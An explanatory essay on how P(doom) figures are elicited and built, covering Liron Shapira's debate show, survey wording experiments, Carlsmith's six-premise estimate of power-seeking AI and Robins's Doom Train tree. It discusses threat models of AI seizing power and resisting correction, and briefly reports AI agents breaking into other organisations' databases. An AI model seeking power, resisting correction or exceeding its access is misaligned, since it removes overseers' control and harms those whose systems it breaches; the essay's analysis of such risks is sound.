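Shapira calls estimates from 10% to 90% the "sane zone". His best argument is that people at 20% and 80% should support much the same policies, whereas at 5% he has some sympathy for taking the gamble, given how much good AI might do. It is reasonable to group estimates by what people should do about them, but calling one group "sane" judges the people who make the estimates. He told Robins that someone who says 4% is probably "being dumb".

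Shapira has also moved the boundary of the zone. When Robins reached 8%, Shapira extended it to anything above 5%. He told the video makers that going below 10% was "kinda crazy", but about two weeks later, in the Destiny episode, he called 5% the lower edge. A few minutes afterwards he allowed that 5% might be outside the zone. Robins had heard about the zone before he revised his 3%, so he had a reason to want a higher figure. Destiny heard about it only after he had said 5%, an answer Shapira greeted with a cheer. Guests who have watched the show before appearing on it also know which answers Shapira likes.

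### How Shapira presses for a number

Destiny had told Shapira that he had not read deeply about AI risk, so Shapira invited a wild guess that could be "off by a factor of ten". This tolerance makes the question easier to answer, but it means that an answer of 1% could stand for anything from 0.1% to 10%. At the end of the episode, Shapira said that 5% was sane and that 2% would have been an insane bet, although those figures differ by a factor of only 2.5, which is within the tolerance he had offered.

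Shapira specified the outcome and the date, then asked Vardi for a probability three times. Each time Vardi answered in words, such as "very, very unlikely". Shapira then suggested "Less than one percent?" and Vardi repeated it, adding that such numbers come out of thin air. The figure came from Shapira, and Vardi might also have agreed to "less than five percent" if Shapira had suggested that instead.

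Vardi had also answered a narrower question than Shapira asked, because he at first took P(doom) to mean an AI deciding by itself to kill everyone. About half an hour later, after they had discussed a mad scientist who tells an AI to destroy humanity, he said he was revising his beliefs.

After discussing with Robins how 38% became 3%, Shapira told him to forget the maths, close his eyes and give his intuition, which was also 3%. Asking for an intuition can help, because a person may know things that a list of eleven claims leaves out, but it can also bring back whatever the person believed before the conversation. Robins saw that a listener might suspect him of choosing his adjustments to reach a number he already held. He replied that his intuition had come from the same considerations as the adjustments. The two numbers would match under either explanation, so the match doesn't show which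 is right.

Shapira also restates low figures as bets. When Robins said 5%, Shapira pointed out that this meant 19 to 1 odds on survival, and that people buy houses when they are that sure they won't move. He then described the bet backwards, with himself staking $19,000 against Robins's $1,000, and had to correct himself. Since he made this mistake despite using odds all the time, his guests probably don't find them intuitive either.

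Restating a 5% P(doom) as 95% confidence that there will be no catastrophe makes it sound overconfident. Robins replied that he was not sure of any particular future, and that his 95% covered many different ones, such as nobody building AGI, AGI going well, or people fixing a dangerous system at the last minute. This is a good answer because high confidence in such a broad claim can be quite modest.

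Betting on extinction is also impractical because the winner cannot collect. Destiny asked whether anyone had staked their net worth on doom. Shapira said the only workable version is to take the money now and repay a larger sum later if the world survives. He would accept a million dollars now and owe ten million later if his P(doom) were 99%, but at 50% he still saves for retirement. Destiny added that he might turn down a bet with excellent odds if it put everything he owned at risk, so willingness to bet depends on a person's risk tolerance as well as their beliefs.

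### Why Shapira thinks debate helps

Shapira told the video makers that he looks for the smartest guests he can find, asks why their P(doom) isn't at least 50%, and tries to change their minds. He said the show aims to raise both awareness of the risk of extinction and the quality of public argument about it. These aims can conflict, because a guest with a good new reason for optimism would improve the argument while making the danger seem smaller. Shapira has a financial reason to favour raising awareness, since advertising brings in only about $400 a month and he relies on donations from viewers who care about the cause.

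Shapira argues that prominent people can say almost anything on a podcast because the host doesn't challenge them. Such interviews frustrated him before he started his show, and he often cites the investor Marc Andreessen, who dismissed the danger by saying that AI is "just math". He thinks nobody understands a position until someone has challenged it, and that society has too few places where this happens. He wants a forum so well known that the heads of AI companies can't comfortably refuse to appear. He says Sam Altman and Dario Amodei have not answered his invitations.

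The show can do little to test the reasoning of such people as long as they stay away. Shapira put Andreessen's remark to Destiny, admitted he wasn't sure what Andreessen had meant by it, and replied that tigers are just maths too. Destiny, who loathes Andreessen, agreed. No one was there to defend the remark, and a defender might have made a better case for it.

One of Shapira's own stories is also a reason not to assume that the winner of a debate has the better case. In 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky debated the programmer George Hotz, and some viewers thought Hotz had won. A couple of weeks later Shapira debated Hotz, defending much the same view as Yudkowsky, and viewers told Shapira he had won. If the viewers were right both times, the difference probably came from how well each man argued that day.

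### On stage, in interviews and in the Senate

| Setting | Who asks | Who hears | Outcome defined? | Second figure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doom Debates episodes | Shapira, who argues for about 50% | Online viewers, many of them already worried about AI | Sometimes, if the guest insists | Yes, from Robins and Destiny |
| LessOnline debate, June 2026 | Nobody asks for a P(doom) | Conference audience, then online viewers | Terms of the claims defined on request | No |
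| Talk to video makers, February 2026 | The organiser | Other participants, then online viewers | No, though Shapira gave a period | No |
| Lex Fridman's interview with Sundar Pichai, June 2025 | Fridman, who gives his own 10% | General podcast audience | Loosely | No, and no first figure |
| US Senate AI Insight Forums, 2023 | The organisers | Senators and invited experts | Not on public record | Not on public record |

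At LessOnline, a conference in Berkeley, Shapira defended three claims against members of the audience. Listeners controlled how long each challenger spoke. Everyone had a flag, and when about half the flags were up, the producer called the next person. The session fit ten turns into less than forty minutes. Shapira told the challengers not to take the flags personally, since people might be tired of his answers. The flags kept exchanges from dragging on, but they also cut some off mid-argument.

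When people had no P(doom) to defend, they spent more time on what the claims meant, and part of their apparent disagreement was over the meaning of "soon". The first challenger doubted that godlike superintelligence would arrive before 2032, and Shapira replied that 2032 still counted as soon. When another challenger asked him to define the word, he said he meant roughly ten years, though even 2050 would be "pretty soon".

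Having several challengers was most useful on the last claim, that the world would be deadly even if developers learned to align superintelligence. A single guest might have dropped the point after Shapira's first reply. One challenger argued that the first aligned system would be far enough ahead to keep all the others in check. Two more pressed the same weakness in different ways, until Shapira explained that he was assuming at least five rival powers, each with its own superintelligence. The last challenger, Marius, said that Shapira needed to justify this assumption because it made his case easier. Asked whether a single winner was more likely, Shapira said that he hadn't thought about it and "could go either way".

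At the February talk, the organiser asked Shapira to define P(doom) before the others answered in turn. Shapira gave his 50%, said that anything under 10% made no sense to him, and, when asked, named a period of about twenty years, but he never said which outcome he meant. Ten of the eleven people who then spoke gave some sort of estimate, and nobody named a figure below 10%. They might have given the same answers without hearing him, since most of them had chosen to make videos about the dangers of AI.

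Their reasons varied widely. One took his 10–20% from Geoffrey Hinton and a survey because he felt he lacked the expertise to form his own view. Another gave 80% if someone builds superintelligence, and less overall because people might prevent that. A third said 25–30%, but thought she would say 45% if she could hear what AI companies discuss in private. If she expects that information to raise her estimate that far, she should already be close to 45%. Shapira told the one participant who had no figure that he should get one that day.

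In a general interview, the question gets much less time. Metacast's *#471* (2025), a summary of Fridman's conversation with Pichai, the head of Google, lists existential risk alongside search, self-driving cars and smart glasses among the many subjects of an interview lasting more than two hours. Fridman explained P(doom) to listeners as the probability that AI destroys civilisation, and put his own at about 10%, according to El Cronista. His definition gives no date and could include outcomes short of human extinction.

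Pichai acknowledged the risk but declined to give a number, and Fridman's role as interviewer was not to argue him towards one. El Cronista still claimed in a headline that he had confessed AI would destroy civilisation.

The organisers of the Senate's AI Insight Forums also asked participants for a figure. The meetings were closed, so there is no public recording of how the organisers worded the question or whether anyone changed their answer. Privacy may have made some experts more candid, but those who worked for AI companies had a reason for caution that podcast guests don't have, because they were answering in front of people who could regulate them.

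## How wording and answer format change the number

Shapira's guests answer differently worded questions, but they are also different people, so his episodes cannot show how much the wording matters. A survey can measure this by giving randomly chosen groups different versions of a question. If the groups are large and their answers differ clearly, the wording is the likely reason.

### Three versions of one question

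In October 2023 AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, surveyed AI researchers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the results. Each respondent saw one of three versions of a question about extinction. All three asked for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", but they differed in the cause they named or the time limit they set.

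| Cause named in the question | Time limit | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "future AI advances" | None | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | None | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| "future AI advances" | 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The 10% answer to the question about control is odd, because that question covers only some of the cases that the general question covers. If humanity dies out because it cannot control advanced AI, then advances in AI have caused its extinction. The answer to the control question should therefore be no higher than the answer to the general one. The same thing happened in 2022, when a group of 149 researchers gave a median of 5% for the general question and a group of 162 gave 10% for the one about control. Nobody saw both versions, so nobody contradicted themselves, but the two groups' answers are inconsistent.

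Chance is unlikely to explain the difference between the 2023 means. They are 3.2 percentage points apart, about 2.7 times the standard error, which is the typical gap that random assignment alone would produce. Naming a specific way to lose control may have made the disaster easier to imagine. Some respondents may also have taken "human inability to control" as given and estimated how likely extinction would be in that case. The survey cannot separate these explanations.

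The 100-year limit lowered the mean by only 1.8 points, about 1.7 standard errors, which could be chance. Either the researchers expected nearly all of the danger to come within a century, or they gave the limit little thought. A ten-year limit might have had a much larger effect. Every version of the question counted extinction and severe disempowerment together, so the survey didn't test whether answers change when "doom" means extinction alone. That ambiguity causes the most trouble in conversations about P(doom).

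Wording had a larger effect when Grace and colleagues asked about dates. They asked some respondents how likely it was that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by given years. They asked others for the years when the chance of this would reach given levels. The first group put a 50% chance 34 years away, and the second put it 17 years away. A P(doom) with a deadline depends partly on when powerful AI will arrive, so "How likely is doom by 2050?" may get less alarming answers than "When would the risk reach 50%?" Grace and colleagues did not test this with questions about doom.

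### From 2% to one in 30 million

Changing the question moved the AI researchers' average by a few points, but in another experiment, answers from members of the public changed by a factor of several hundred thousand. The Forecasting Research Institute ran this experiment alongside its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, whose participants were experts and superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, described the experiment in an interview with the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez, published as *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024).

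The institute recruited several hundred people through Prolific, an online platform for finding survey participants, and asked them about the same risks. Their median estimate was 5% for human extinction from any cause by 2100, and 2% for extinction caused by AI. These answers seemed reasonable because they fell between those of the superforecasters and the experts. The institute then showed the same people eight or ten unlikely events with their true probabilities and asked again. The medians fell to one in 15 million for any cause and one in 30 million for AI.

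The estimated chance of extinction from AI had fallen from 2% to one in 30 million, a factor of 600,000. In a world of eight billion people, the first figure means 160 million expected deaths and the second about 270. A government deciding how much to spend on prevention would reach very different conclusions from the two figures.

However, the ratio of the median for AI to the median for all causes hardly changed, going from 40% in the first round to 50% in the second. The comparison is rough because the medians come from separate questions, but it suggests that people had a fairly steady sense of how AI compares with other dangers and almost no idea how large the danger was in absolute terms.

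Karger suspects that people who give a low number often cannot tell 2% from one in 300,000, in which case examples might help them. But the examples may also have lowered their answers. When the institute removed the least likely events from its list of examples, several people chose the lowest number still on it. They may have meant only that extinction was about as unlikely as anything they had seen. If so, one in 30 million is no better an estimate than the 2% it replaced.

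The second round also changed the format from percentages to "1 in X" odds, so the examples may not explain the whole fall. Commenters on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* disagreed about this. One thought the format would matter even with few examples, because people see odds in lotteries and percentages in election forecasts. Another expected the tiny probabilities in the examples to matter more and suggested a test in which one group would see very unlikely events with percentages and another would see everyday events with odds, such as 1 in 6 for a roll of a die. If the first group gave lower estimates of extinction, the examples would be the main cause, and if the second did, the format would be.

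Some evidence suggests that format matters by itself. According to *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023), people generally find a risk of "1 in 20" more worrying than the same risk written as 5%. Someone who wants to express slight worry might therefore choose a smaller probability when answering in odds. This effect fits the direction of the change, but it seems far too weak to explain a factor of 600,000.

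Experts may be less easily swayed. An employee of the institute, replying to readers in a personal capacity, pointed out that most of the experts had already formed careful views and that superforecasters are used to probabilities. A reader answered that experts could be much steadier than the public and still lower their estimates by a factor of 10,000. Grace and colleagues think AI researchers' estimates are unlikely to fall drastically, partly because those who had thought more about AI risk gave higher numbers. This is weak evidence, since people who already worry about AI probably spend more time thinking about it. As of Karger's interview in September 2024, the institute had not yet tried the experiment on experts or superforecasters.

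### Anchors and round numbers

Anchoring is people's tendency to give an estimate close to a number they have just seen or heard, even if that number isn't evidence about the answer. The people who chose the lowest probability on the institute's list may have been anchored by the numbers on it. An open-ended question can also anchor people. One reader of the institute's announcement suspected that asking for a percentage makes people think of numbers between 1 and 99.

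Karger's story about Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, fits this suspicion. A journalist on a *New York Times* podcast asked her how likely AI was to cause human extinction. As Karger remembers it, she said she had to be an optimist and leaned towards a low risk. When the journalist asked whether she meant zero, she replied, "Not zero. Maybe like 15%." She seems to have chosen 15% because it sounds small on a scale from 0 to 100, although it is more than seven times the public's first median estimate for AI-caused extinction.

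Thinking about a risk may also raise the number. In *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, the institute says that people usually treat a very small probability as zero, but treat it as much larger than it is once someone asks them to think about it. The question itself changes how likely doom seems to such a person, so they have no single P(doom) for an interviewer to discover.

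People also favour round percentages. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025), a study of forecasts by AI systems, tests prompts meant to counter anchoring and round numbers, and cites earlier psychological research on each. Rounding probably exaggerated the gap between the AI Impacts medians. Under the control wording, 51.4% of researchers gave a probability of at least 10%, compared with 41.2% under the wording with the lowest share. If many people answer 5% or 10% and few answer in between, a modest shift like this can double the median. The mean, which is less sensitive to such jumps, was only about a fifth higher under the control wording than under the general one.

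Rounding distorts small probabilities the most. Rounding 48% to 50% hardly matters, but a person who puts the risk at 1 in 1,000 and answers in whole percentages has to say either 0%, which means doom is impossible, or 1%, which is ten times too high. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* suggests that frequencies such as "1 in 1,000" may work better for chances below 1%. A comment on *Identify and validate better methods of eliciting low-probability forecasts* proposes asking first for a rough range, such as between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, then narrowing it. A debate host could do this in a few seconds and learn whether a guest who says "under 1%" means 1 in 200 or 1 in a million.

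### When 30% and 18% are the same view

Suppose a woman thinks there is a 60% chance that someone will build superintelligence this century, and a 30% chance of doom if they do. If she sees no other way for AI to cause doom, her unconditional probability for the century is:

0.60 × 0.30 = 0.18

If someone asks for her P(doom), she can honestly answer either 30%, her conditional probability, or 18%, her unconditional one.

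In a debate, a change in how the host frames the question can make a researcher seem to have changed her mind when she hasn't. She might say 30% at the start because the host has been talking about superintelligence, and 18% at the end because he now asks about "this century". Her odds would appear to have fallen by roughly half, and viewers would think she had heard something reassuring.

A real change in a guest's p(doom) can also mislead viewers. Suppose she thinks superintelligence has a 60% chance of arriving this century and a 30% chance of causing catastrophe if it does, which gives a p(doom) of 18%. If the host convinces her that it is certain to arrive, her p(doom) should rise to 30%, even if she thinks superintelligence is no more dangerous than before. Asking for the two probabilities separately would show which one had changed.

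There is little direct evidence of how much the condition changes people's answers. The AI Impacts survey also asked researchers to assume that machines able to outperform humans at every task would one day exist, and to divide 100% among several kinds of outcome for humanity. The median for "extremely bad" outcomes, with human extinction as the example, was 5%, and the mean was 9%.

This mean is lower than all three means from the direct questions, even though assuming that such powerful machines will exist should raise the estimate. The answer format may be the reason, because people dividing 100% among good and bad outcomes can see how little a high probability of disaster leaves for everything else, while the direct questions mention only the disaster. But the condition and the format changed together, so we can't separate their effects from this comparison.

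A condition in the question may also help explain a much higher figure from a public event at Harvard University. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the audience's median estimate rose from 50% to 70% after a talk and a two-sided conversation. The question was about advanced AI "developed unimpeded", so the answers, like Nate Soares's figure of at least 95%, leave out the chance that governments step in. The people who chose to attend may also have been more worried than most, so the 70% doesn't show how much the condition contributed.

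### What this suggests about spoken questions

None of the experiments on wording or format used a debate, so nobody knows how strongly these effects apply to a guest who answers aloud. The spoken question resembles the first round of the institute's experiment, since guests usually answer in percentages and see no list of unlikely events. If they react as the public did, they will give much higher numbers than they would after seeing such a list. The effect is probably strongest for guests who have thought little about the subject, while a researcher who has given the same figure for years may just repeat it.

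Shapira's own 50% and his "sane zone" could act as anchors and pull guests' answers upwards. His suggestion of "Less than one percent?" to Moshe Vardi could have pulled Vardi's answer down. It is hard to say whether anchors matter more in a debate than in a survey. Unlike someone filling in an anonymous survey, a guest has a reason to distrust a number that comes from an opponent and may have to defend his answer, but he may also find it awkward to give an answer that his host has just called foolish.

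Earlier questions may also affect the final figure. Grace and colleagues asked when machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, and the combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. When they asked about every *occupation*, the forecast gave a 50% chance by 2116, although the two questions seem to describe nearly the same event. Respondents who got the occupation question had first considered particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver. Grace and colleagues suggest that thinking through these examples may have changed respondents' expectations.

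Shapira takes guests through specific claims before he asks for a second figure, so some of the change could come from thinking about the details, regardless of how good his arguments are. To test this, a researcher could randomly assign people to discuss the same claims with a host who argues for doom, a host who argues against it, or one who only asks questions. All participants would give their first figure in private, before hearing the host's, and answer exactly the same question at the end.

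## Building the number from separate steps

Yoshua Bengio worked out his 20% from several smaller estimates. In the 2023 interview in which he gave the figure, he put the chance that AI would reach human-level abilities within ten years at 50%. He thought it more likely than not that AI, or people using it, would turn the technology against humanity on a large scale. If that second estimate is 50%, the two multiply to:

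0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25

This is already more than 20%, so Bengio must have included something else, perhaps the chance that humanity survives the attack. Taken literally, his numbers imply a further factor of at most 0.8, since 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20.

Knowing the parts makes the 20% easier to dispute. Bengio was considering AI that arrives by about 2033, and he included deliberate misuse by people. Someone who accepts the rest of his reasoning but is certain that human-level AI will arrive by then should estimate 40%.

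The calculation uses a basic rule of probability:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B if A happens)

The last factor is a conditional probability. Multiplying also works for a longer chain, as long as each estimate assumes that all the earlier steps have happened. The rule is then exact, even if the steps strongly influence one another. Most mistakes come from estimating each step without that assumption and then multiplying.

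### Carlsmith's six premises

Joseph Carlsmith made a much more detailed calculation for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He considers one route to catastrophe, in which AI systems seek power for their own purposes and humans permanently lose control by 2070. He breaks this route into six premises and estimates the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones are true.

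| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI that beats the best humans at tasks that bring power, makes plans, and understands what power would do for it | 65% | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| Building systems that won't seek power in unintended ways is much harder than building ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
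| Some systems in use seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| The problem grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The two 40% figures lower the total most. On the third premise, Carlsmith expected full alignment to be very hard, but he thought ordinary testing would reveal many problems before release and companies would fear regulation and lawsuits. On the fifth, he pointed out that a trillion dollars of damage is about six Hurricane Katrinas, which is far less severe than humans losing control. The world might still organize an effective response at that point.

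He called his estimate "highly-unstable". His central figure varied with his mood, from about 1% to 10%. Using low values for every premise gave an overall estimate of about 1%, and using high values gave about 40%.

In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall figure to above 10%, but the note announcing this gives no new numbers for the premises. Earlier arrival of powerful AI cannot fully explain the increase, because even certainty about the first premise would have raised the product only to 7.9% (5.1 ÷ 0.65). He must also have grown more worried about a later step or about scenarios outside the list.

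### The Doom Train as a branching tree

Carlsmith lists things that have to go wrong, whereas Liron Shapira's Doom Train lists reasons things might go right, and anyone who believes one of them can get off before reaching doom. Liam Robins, the student who went through the list on Shapira's show in 2025, published new answers in August 2026 in *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*. His inside view is 42.22%, up from about 37.5% a year earlier, and he lowers it to 17.42% after allowing for other people's opinions.

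| Claim | Robins, 2025 | Robins, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. AGI isn't coming soon | 15% | 5% |
| 2. AI can't go far beyond human intelligence | 1% | 1% |
| 3. AI won't be a physical threat | 1% | 1% |
| 4. Intelligence yields moral goodness | 30% | 15% |
| 5. We have a safe AI development process | 20%, with claim 6 | 30%, with claim 6 |
| 6. AI capabilities will rise at a manageable pace | See claim 5 | See claim 5 |
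| 7. AI won't try to conquer the universe | 25% | 25% |
| 8. Aligning superintelligence is a tractable problem | 20% | 20% |
| 9. Once we solve that problem, we'll enjoy peace | 80% | 80% |
| 10. Unaligned superintelligence will spare us | 1% | 1% |
| 11. AI doomerism is bad epistemology | No figure | No figure |

Robins merged the fifth and sixth claims into a single reworded claim that if a misaligned AGI emerges, humans will notice and stop it in time. He did not try to put a number on the eleventh, which is an objection to the whole way of reasoning.

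The question about peace arises only if the AI is harmless or aligned, so the remaining answers do not form a single chain. Treating them as one and multiplying everything together would give 6.6% for 2026, less than a sixth of Robins's total.

The tree below is reconstructed from his published inputs and totals. It starts with all futures and shows what share drops out at each step.

| Where futures leave the train | 2025 | 2026 | What happens to them |
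|---|---|---|---|
| AGI doesn't come soon | 15.0% | 5.0% | Safe |
| AI doesn't go far beyond humans | 0.9% | 1.0% | Safe |
| AI isn't a physical threat | 0.8% | 0.9% | Safe if peace holds |
| AI turns out morally good | 25.0% | 14.0% | Safe if peace holds |
| AI has no drive to conquer | 14.6% | 19.8% | Safe if peace holds |
| People solve alignment | 8.7% | 11.9% | Safe if peace holds |
| Unaligned AI spares humanity | 0.3% | 0.5% | Narrow escape |
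| Humans stop the AI | 6.9% | 14.1% | Narrow escape |
| They never leave | 27.7% | 32.9% | Doom |

The bottom figure for 2026 comes from multiplying the chances of staying on:

0.95 × 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.85 × 0.75 × 0.80 × 0.99 × 0.70 = 0.329

The four branches with a harmless or aligned AI total 46.6%. Robins gives peace an 80% chance, so it fails in a fifth of those futures, which adds 9.3 percentage points:

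32.9% + (0.20 × 46.6%) = 42.2%

The same tree gives 37.5% for his 2025 answers. It also reproduces the probabilities he reports for the two kinds of future in which humanity survives. Narrow escapes get 14.58% in 2026 and 7.28% in 2025, and comfortable ones get 43.20% and 55.18%. A wrongly arranged tree would be unlikely to reproduce all of these numbers.

The tree also makes some of Robins's assumptions visible. More than a fifth of the probability of doom comes from futures in which the AI itself is not dangerous but peace fails anyway. Robins counts every such failure as doom, though some might leave most people alive. Robins also counts the 5% of futures in which AGI doesn't arrive by about 2040 as safe, though AGI could still arrive later and cause a catastrophe.

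### What changes when one answer changes

Cutting Robins's answer on moral goodness alone from 30% to 15% in the 2025 tree raises the probability of doom from 37.5% to about 42%. The increase is small because most of the futures that no longer avoid doom at that step avoid it at a later one, and because the tree already counted a fifth of the morally good futures as doom.

With Shapira's own 2%, the total would have been about 46%. The answer on peace affects the total more, though the two men spent only about three minutes on it. The peace question applies in nearly half of Robins's futures, so lowering his answer from 80% to 50% would have raised the total to 52%. Robins told Shapira that the 80% was "based on vibes".

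Robins had changed other answers before the episode. He had earlier put the seventh claim at 50%, mostly because he gave a 40% chance that AI would be aligned without special effort. He lowered that estimate to 15% after reading research from Anthropic on misbehaviour by AI agents. This revision alone raises the probability of doom in the tree from 31% to 37.5%.

Between 2025 and 2026, Robins changed three answers. He became more confident that AGI would come soon because AI agents had improved so much. He became more doubtful that intelligence brings goodness, because AI systems had done things they admitted were wrong, such as breaking into other organisations' databases. But he became more hopeful that people would stop a dangerous system, since such incidents had alarmed companies and governments before anything catastrophic happened.

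The last two changes almost cancel out. If AGI arrives by 2040, the tree gives a 44.2% chance of doom with his 2025 answers and 44.4% with his 2026 answers. Nearly all of the rise in his inside view therefore comes from his revised estimate of when AGI will arrive. His view of how dangerous AGI would be barely changed, even though he took the year's incidents seriously.

### Why more steps tend to give a smaller number

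Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks calculations of this kind often go wrong, and he calls the error the multiple-stage fallacy. The blogger Jeff Kaufman (2016) quotes and replies to his argument in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*. One of Yudkowsky's complaints is that people avoid extreme probabilities. People who give every step a moderate probability can make an event look unlikely by adding steps.

For example, someone who gives each of ten steps a 90% chance gets a total of 35%. At 80% per step, the total drops to 11%. Most people would call both 80% and 90% "quite likely" and might not notice which they had chosen, but the totals differ by a factor of about three.

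Splitting a step into parts should not change its overall probability. If a step has an 80% chance and someone divides it into four equally likely parts, each part must have a probability of about 95%. Someone who assigns 80% to each part lowers the step's probability to 41% without any new information about it.

On the Doom Train, this bias works against Shapira. He offers his guests many chances to get off, and a guest who politely gives each of ten exits a 10% chance ends up with only a 35% chance of doom. If he instead listed ten things that must go right for humanity to survive, a guest who gave each a 10% chance of failing would end up with 65%. A host could therefore lower a guest's figure by adding exits or raise it by adding conditions for survival.

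*Multiple stages of fallacy* (2023), a LessWrong post, claims that estimating the probability of AI takeover in stages gives answers that are systematically too low. Its author is 75% confident that its claims are largely right. The claim is plausible when every step leads towards takeover, but it cannot hold for every way of dividing the problem, because listing the steps towards safety instead would make the estimate of takeover too high.

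Carlsmith knew about the objection and tried to check whether it applied to his estimate. He rewrote his argument with three premises instead of six and gave them probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, which multiply to 4.6%. He also restated the premises to describe how humanity might avoid catastrophe, and again got a probability of about 95% that it would. These results are somewhat reassuring, but he admitted that he had grown used to thinking in terms of the original six premises, so people who had never seen them would provide a better test.

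Yudkowsky had used one of Kaufman's posts as an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious" example. The post estimated the chance that cryonics works, meaning that future technology revives people frozen after death. Kaufman replied that he had wanted cryonics to work and had decided in advance what probability would persuade him to sign up. He accepted that combining moderate probabilities can produce a wrong estimate. His first version included so many vague "other" categories that they alone gave a 75% chance of failure, and he later corrected this.

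Kaufman's best evidence for the method comes from business. Companies often estimate what share of a website's visitors will become customers by multiplying the shares who get through each stage, and he says this works much better than guessing the final share directly. However, a company can observe thousands of visitors at every stage. Nobody can measure how often humans stop a misaligned superintelligence, so the method's success in business does little to show that the numbers in a P(doom) calculation are accurate.

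### Routes that the list leaves out

A chain of steps gives the probability of only one route to catastrophe, so Carlsmith describes his result as a lower bound on the risk from power-seeking AI. It omits other routes, such as someone building a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without a strong incentive. He would have added a percentage point or two for such cases. He also left out the danger that people use obedient AI to do terrible things.

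In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) object to putting every danger into one multiplication. An AI that acts on its own aims needs a good deal of autonomy, but an AI that helps a person commit mass murder might need very little, so multiplying by autonomy would understate the second danger. They would trace each route to catastrophe separately, including careless organisations and competition between developers.

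Two economists use a tree that has more than one path to disaster. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, ask whether AI that can do all economically valuable work will arrive, whether it will take over important decisions, whether its aims will be misaligned, and whether it will resist later correction. The last question matters because even an AI with good aims at the start could become harmful as circumstances change. With p₁ to p₄ as the probabilities of these four things, they calculate:

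P(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

If all four inputs are 50%, the path through early misalignment has a probability of 12.5% and the path through later failure adds 6.25%, for a total of about 19%. Growiec and Prettner compare this with Bengio's 20% as an illustration, but they chose the four inputs themselves, and these do not resemble his actual calculation.

Leaving out ways to avoid catastrophe, by contrast, makes doom look too likely. Robins's tree, for example, doesn't include a treaty that stops anyone from building superintelligence. His rewording of the fifth and sixth claims covers only what people do after a misaligned AGI has emerged. If he gave such a treaty a 20% chance and thought it would remove the danger, his inside-view estimate would fall from 42% to 34%.

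Listing many routes to disaster can also exaggerate the total. The Effective Altruism Forum post *disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* describes this as the mirror image of Yudkowsky's fallacy. Suppose a speaker names ten unrelated ways AI could destroy humanity and gives each a 5% chance. The chance that at least one happens is about 40%. If the right figure for each is 1%, the total is under 10%. A person who isn't used to small probabilities could easily say 5% when 1% would be more accurate.

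### Steps that depend on one another

In the 2025 episode, Shapira called this kind of multiplication "fraught with peril" but good enough for a rough approximation. He later told viewers that he had not designed the eleven stops on his list as independent events. He suspected that an AI that could calculate such things properly would need 11,000 stops.

The number of steps matters less than whether people estimate each one on the assumption that the earlier ones have happened. Suppose engineers have a 50% chance of failing to align a system, and regulators have a 50% chance of failing to notice a dangerous one. Multiplying these gives a 25% chance of both failures, which is correct only if the two are independent. If haste contributes to both, and regulators miss 80% of the systems that engineers failed to align, the chance is 0.5 × 0.8, or 40%.

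Robins did attach conditions to some of his answers. His 80% for peace assumes that people have an aligned superintelligence, and his 30% for stopping an AI assumes that a misaligned one has emerged. But the question about stopping an AI applies only if efforts at alignment have failed and the AI wants to conquer the universe. Someone who had seen this happen might think much less of the developers' competence. If Robins lowered the 30% to 15% for this reason, his total would rise to 49%.

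This adjustment is hard to make in the imagination. Yudkowsky's example is the statistician Nate Silver, who divided Donald Trump's path to the Republican nomination into six stages and underestimated his chances. Yudkowsky suspects that when Silver considered the later stages, he was still picturing the weak candidate he expected rather than one who had just won the earlier contests. Kaufman agrees that people struggle to absorb a surprise that has not happened yet, and considers this a good reason to take staged predictions less seriously.

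### Uncertain numbers and faulty trees

In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an entry in an essay contest run by the philanthropic Future Fund, Bates argues that averages become misleading when a person is very unsure what probability to give each step. Bates's best estimate of catastrophe from out-of-control AGI is about 1.6%, and the essay concludes that the true risk is more likely than not to be below 3%.

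Suppose disaster requires two steps, and the probability of each is equally likely to be 90% or 1%. That gives four equally likely combinations. In one, both steps are likely and the risk is 81%. In the other three, the risk is below 1%, yet the average across all four is still about 21%.

Someone who has to decide today whether to build the system should use the 21%, because she does not know which combination is real. The low figures for most combinations do not make the gamble safer, but they show that research could be very valuable, because it might reveal whether she is in one of the three safe cases or in the deadly one.

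The tree itself may also be wrong. *Probing the Improbable* (2008), a paper on how to assess unlikely disasters, points out that any calculated risk holds only if the argument behind it is correct. A full estimate has to include the chance that it isn't:

P(doom) = P(sound argument) × P(doom if sound) + P(faulty argument) × P(doom if faulty)

Allowing for something the tree omits matters most when the estimate is very low. To illustrate Yann LeCun's estimate of below 0.01%, Growiec and Prettner give powerful AI a 50% chance of arriving and each later failure a 1% chance, which produces about 0.01%. Suppose someone who accepts these numbers also sees a 1% chance that the tree omits something important, and would put doom at 5% in that case. That possibility adds about 0.05 percentage points, five times the original estimate. A similar doubt about Robins's tree would barely change his 42%.

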